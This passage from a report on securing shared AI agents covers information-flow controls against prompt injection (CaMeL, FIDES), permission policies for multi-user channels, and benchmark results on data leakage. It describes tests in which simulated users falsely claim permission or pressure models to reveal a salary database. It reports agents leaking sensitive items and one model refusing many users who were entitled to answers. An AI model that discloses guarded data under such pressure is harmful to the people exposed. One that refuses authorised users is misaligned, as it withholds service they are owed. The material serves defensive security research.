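Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss of seven percentage points is small for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. However, the loss was measured only on AgentDojo's tasks, and CaMeL, like ACE, requires a trusted request.

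*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the plan change as the agent works. FIDES attaches secrecy and integrity labels to data and checks them before each tool call. It can store a tool's result in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The model's context then keeps its existing labels, so restrictions don't accumulate. If planning requires information from the variable, a separate model without tools can read the contents and return an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no.

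The planner can forward a document it has never read, or choose between two steps based on one word. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that FIDES could complete a broad range of tasks with its guarantees in place. Tasks that require the planner to read untrusted free text and then take a sensitive action remain blocked, including much of what people want from an agent that handles their email.

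### When Alice may see revenue and Bob may not

So far, each task has had one set of permissions. Labels are harder to apply when people with different permissions share a conversation with the agent. In Silverlock's example, an agent serves Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question.

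Suppose Alice and Bob share a channel. Both may read the launch plan, which gives a date in March. Only Alice may read the revenue forecast, which shows that the company delayed the launch because sales were 30% below target. Bob asks the agent why the launch moved.

**Common permissions.** The software can limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may read:

*E* = *P*(Alice) ∩ *P*(Bob) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(application)

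The agent finds the plan but not the forecast, so it gives Bob the date but not the reason. Kolhe recommends this approach and insists that the software calculate the intersection before the agent retrieves anything. In an example Kolhe takes from the OpenID Foundation, a finance chief's agent answers a junior analyst's question about the compensation budget and reveals the chief executive's salary to a whole Slack channel. If the agent's token covers only what everyone in the channel may see, the salary never reaches the model, so no filter has to remove it from the answer.

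Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity services company Okta, gives no measurements. The approach also works poorly in large groups, because adding one contractor to a channel of fifty limits the agent to what that contractor may read. A narrow token limits only new reads. If Alice discussed the forecast privately with the agent earlier in the same session, the forecast is already in the context.

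The software can instead give each person a **separate context**, so Bob's never contains the forecast. SEAgent isolates users' histories this way, and *Harness-MU* (2026) describes an agent that works from a separate view of the context for each user. This is the easiest policy to get right. But when the agent helps Bob, it can't use anything Alice told it, even if she would have been happy to share it. Separate contexts also don't settle what the agent should do when Alice asks about revenue in the channel, where Bob will see the reply.

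**Labels checked against recipients.** The software can check a reply's labels much as it checks the audience of a stored memory, and deliver the reply only if

{Alice, Bob} ⊆ readers(reply)

If the forecast was in the context when the model wrote the reply, readers(reply) contains only Alice. The software then has to withhold the reply from Bob, even if it never mentions revenue, because the forecast may have influenced it. To give Bob a useful answer, the software has to leave the forecast out of the context before the model starts writing. Silverlock therefore suggests comparing labels twice, once before data enters the context and again before the output leaves.

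The policies produce different results in two further cases. In the second, Alice has privately told the agent a supplier's name and marked it as something the team may know.

| Policy | Alice asks for the forecast in the channel | Bob asks for the supplier's name |
|---|---|---|
| Common permissions | The agent can't retrieve it | Answered only if the name is also stored where both may read it |
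| Separate contexts | The agent can answer her only in private | Not answered |
| Labels | The agent can answer her only in private | Answered |

Labels preserve the most useful sharing, but somebody has to choose the correct label for every item. Payroll and the help desk don't need them, because typed messages already carry the few facts they exchange. Labels would be worth the work for a project team that shares most of its material and keeps a few documents private.

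Two problems remain under any of these policies. First, the list of recipients can change after delivery. If new members can see the channel's history, someone who joins next week can read an answer that the software checked only against Alice and Bob. Second, a refusal can reveal information. If the agent tells Bob that it can't discuss revenue, he can guess why the launch moved. The agent should give the same reply whether the reason is confidential or isn't in the plan.

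### How well models keep these boundaries themselves

Two sets of tests suggest that models aren't reliable enough to judge what each person may know when everything is in one context, although that design would be much simpler.

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were permitted to read data and then to send a message. In each of 125 simulated office tasks, an agent collects material from its user's email, chats and files, then writes to someone else. By default, four of the items are essential to the message and four are too sensitive to share with the recipient. For example, an agent helping with a negotiation should not disclose the price at which its own side would walk away.

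They measured violations (tasks where the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item), leakage (the average share of sensitive items disclosed), and how much of the essential material reached the recipient. The table shows GPT-5 and the models with the lowest and highest violation rates.

| Model | Violations | Leakage | Essential material conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.80% | 6.08% | 53.08% |
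| GPT-5 | 27.83% | 11.21% | 93.04% |
| Grok-3 | 50.87% | 26.66% | 94.97% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, partly because it left out so much. Across the nine models, those that conveyed more of the essential material also tended to leak more.

Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate only to 21.31%, and also reduced the share of essential material it conveyed to 81.01%. Asking it to reason about the roles of sender and recipient gave similar results, with a violation rate of 22.13% and 84.90% of essential material conveyed. When users listed the sources it should consult and did not first remove anything sensitive, its violation rate nearly doubled, even though none of them was trying to cause a leak.

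The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. GPT-5.2 generated most of the test material and also judged the answers, agreeing with human judges 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Companies also disagree about what is appropriate to share. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they would not bring a 15.8% violation rate down to a level that a payroll department could accept.

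*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included newer models and deliberate attempts to get information. In one test, the model guards a resource such as a salary database. It has the protected data and a list of who may see it in its context, and it talks to authorised and unauthorised simulated users for up to ten rounds. Some unauthorised users falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids unauthorised disclosure, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised users.

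| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked data, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so strict privacy doesn't have to make a model unhelpful. But GLM-5.3 still leaked some data, and a single leak is enough to expose someone's salary.

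Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A company that tests its agent with single questions would miss most of this decline.

Whether having more people in the conversation made leaks more likely depended on the model. Yang and colleagues ran the same attacks on four models with the other speakers removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected data better when alone with the attacker, with a privacy score of 89.6 instead of 78.3. GPT-5.2 did worse alone, leaking in 32% of conversations compared with none when legitimate users were present. A model that protects data in one arrangement may therefore leak it in another, and the company can't easily predict in which arrangement it will fail.

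The scenarios are synthetic, and another language model played the users. The test is also harder than a real deployment needs to be, because the protected data is already in the context and nothing outside the model checks the reply. If the software loaded a salary only for people allowed to see it, the model would not have that salary to reveal to an unauthorised user.

### What has no deployed solution

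Companies can already build much of the protection for a single caller from existing token standards and a harness that blocks calls. No standard includes the Trust Ratchet, so a company that wants one has to write its own and make every enforcement point follow it.

For a conversation with several people, Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that keeps track of permissions all the way from the source to the recipient. Some of the steps have partial answers:

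- **Retrieval.** A search can filter documents by reader, if the permissions on the documents are right.
- **Shared context.** Software can label each item it loads, but people also paste text into a conversation without saying who else may see it.
- **Generation.** No method can reliably show which items influenced a model's answer, so the answer has to inherit every restriction in the context.
- **Saved answers.** A cache can keep each caller's answers separate. To share one safely, it would also need the labels of everything behind the answer.
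- **Delivery.** The software can check the current recipients, but not those who will join the channel later or receive a forwarded copy.

Generation is the hardest of these steps. Better engineering could improve the others, but labeling a model's answer precisely would require a way to trace influence through the model. Until someone finds a way to do this, a shared agent can use either separate contexts or common permissions, and Silverlock concedes that both make it less useful to the people who share it.
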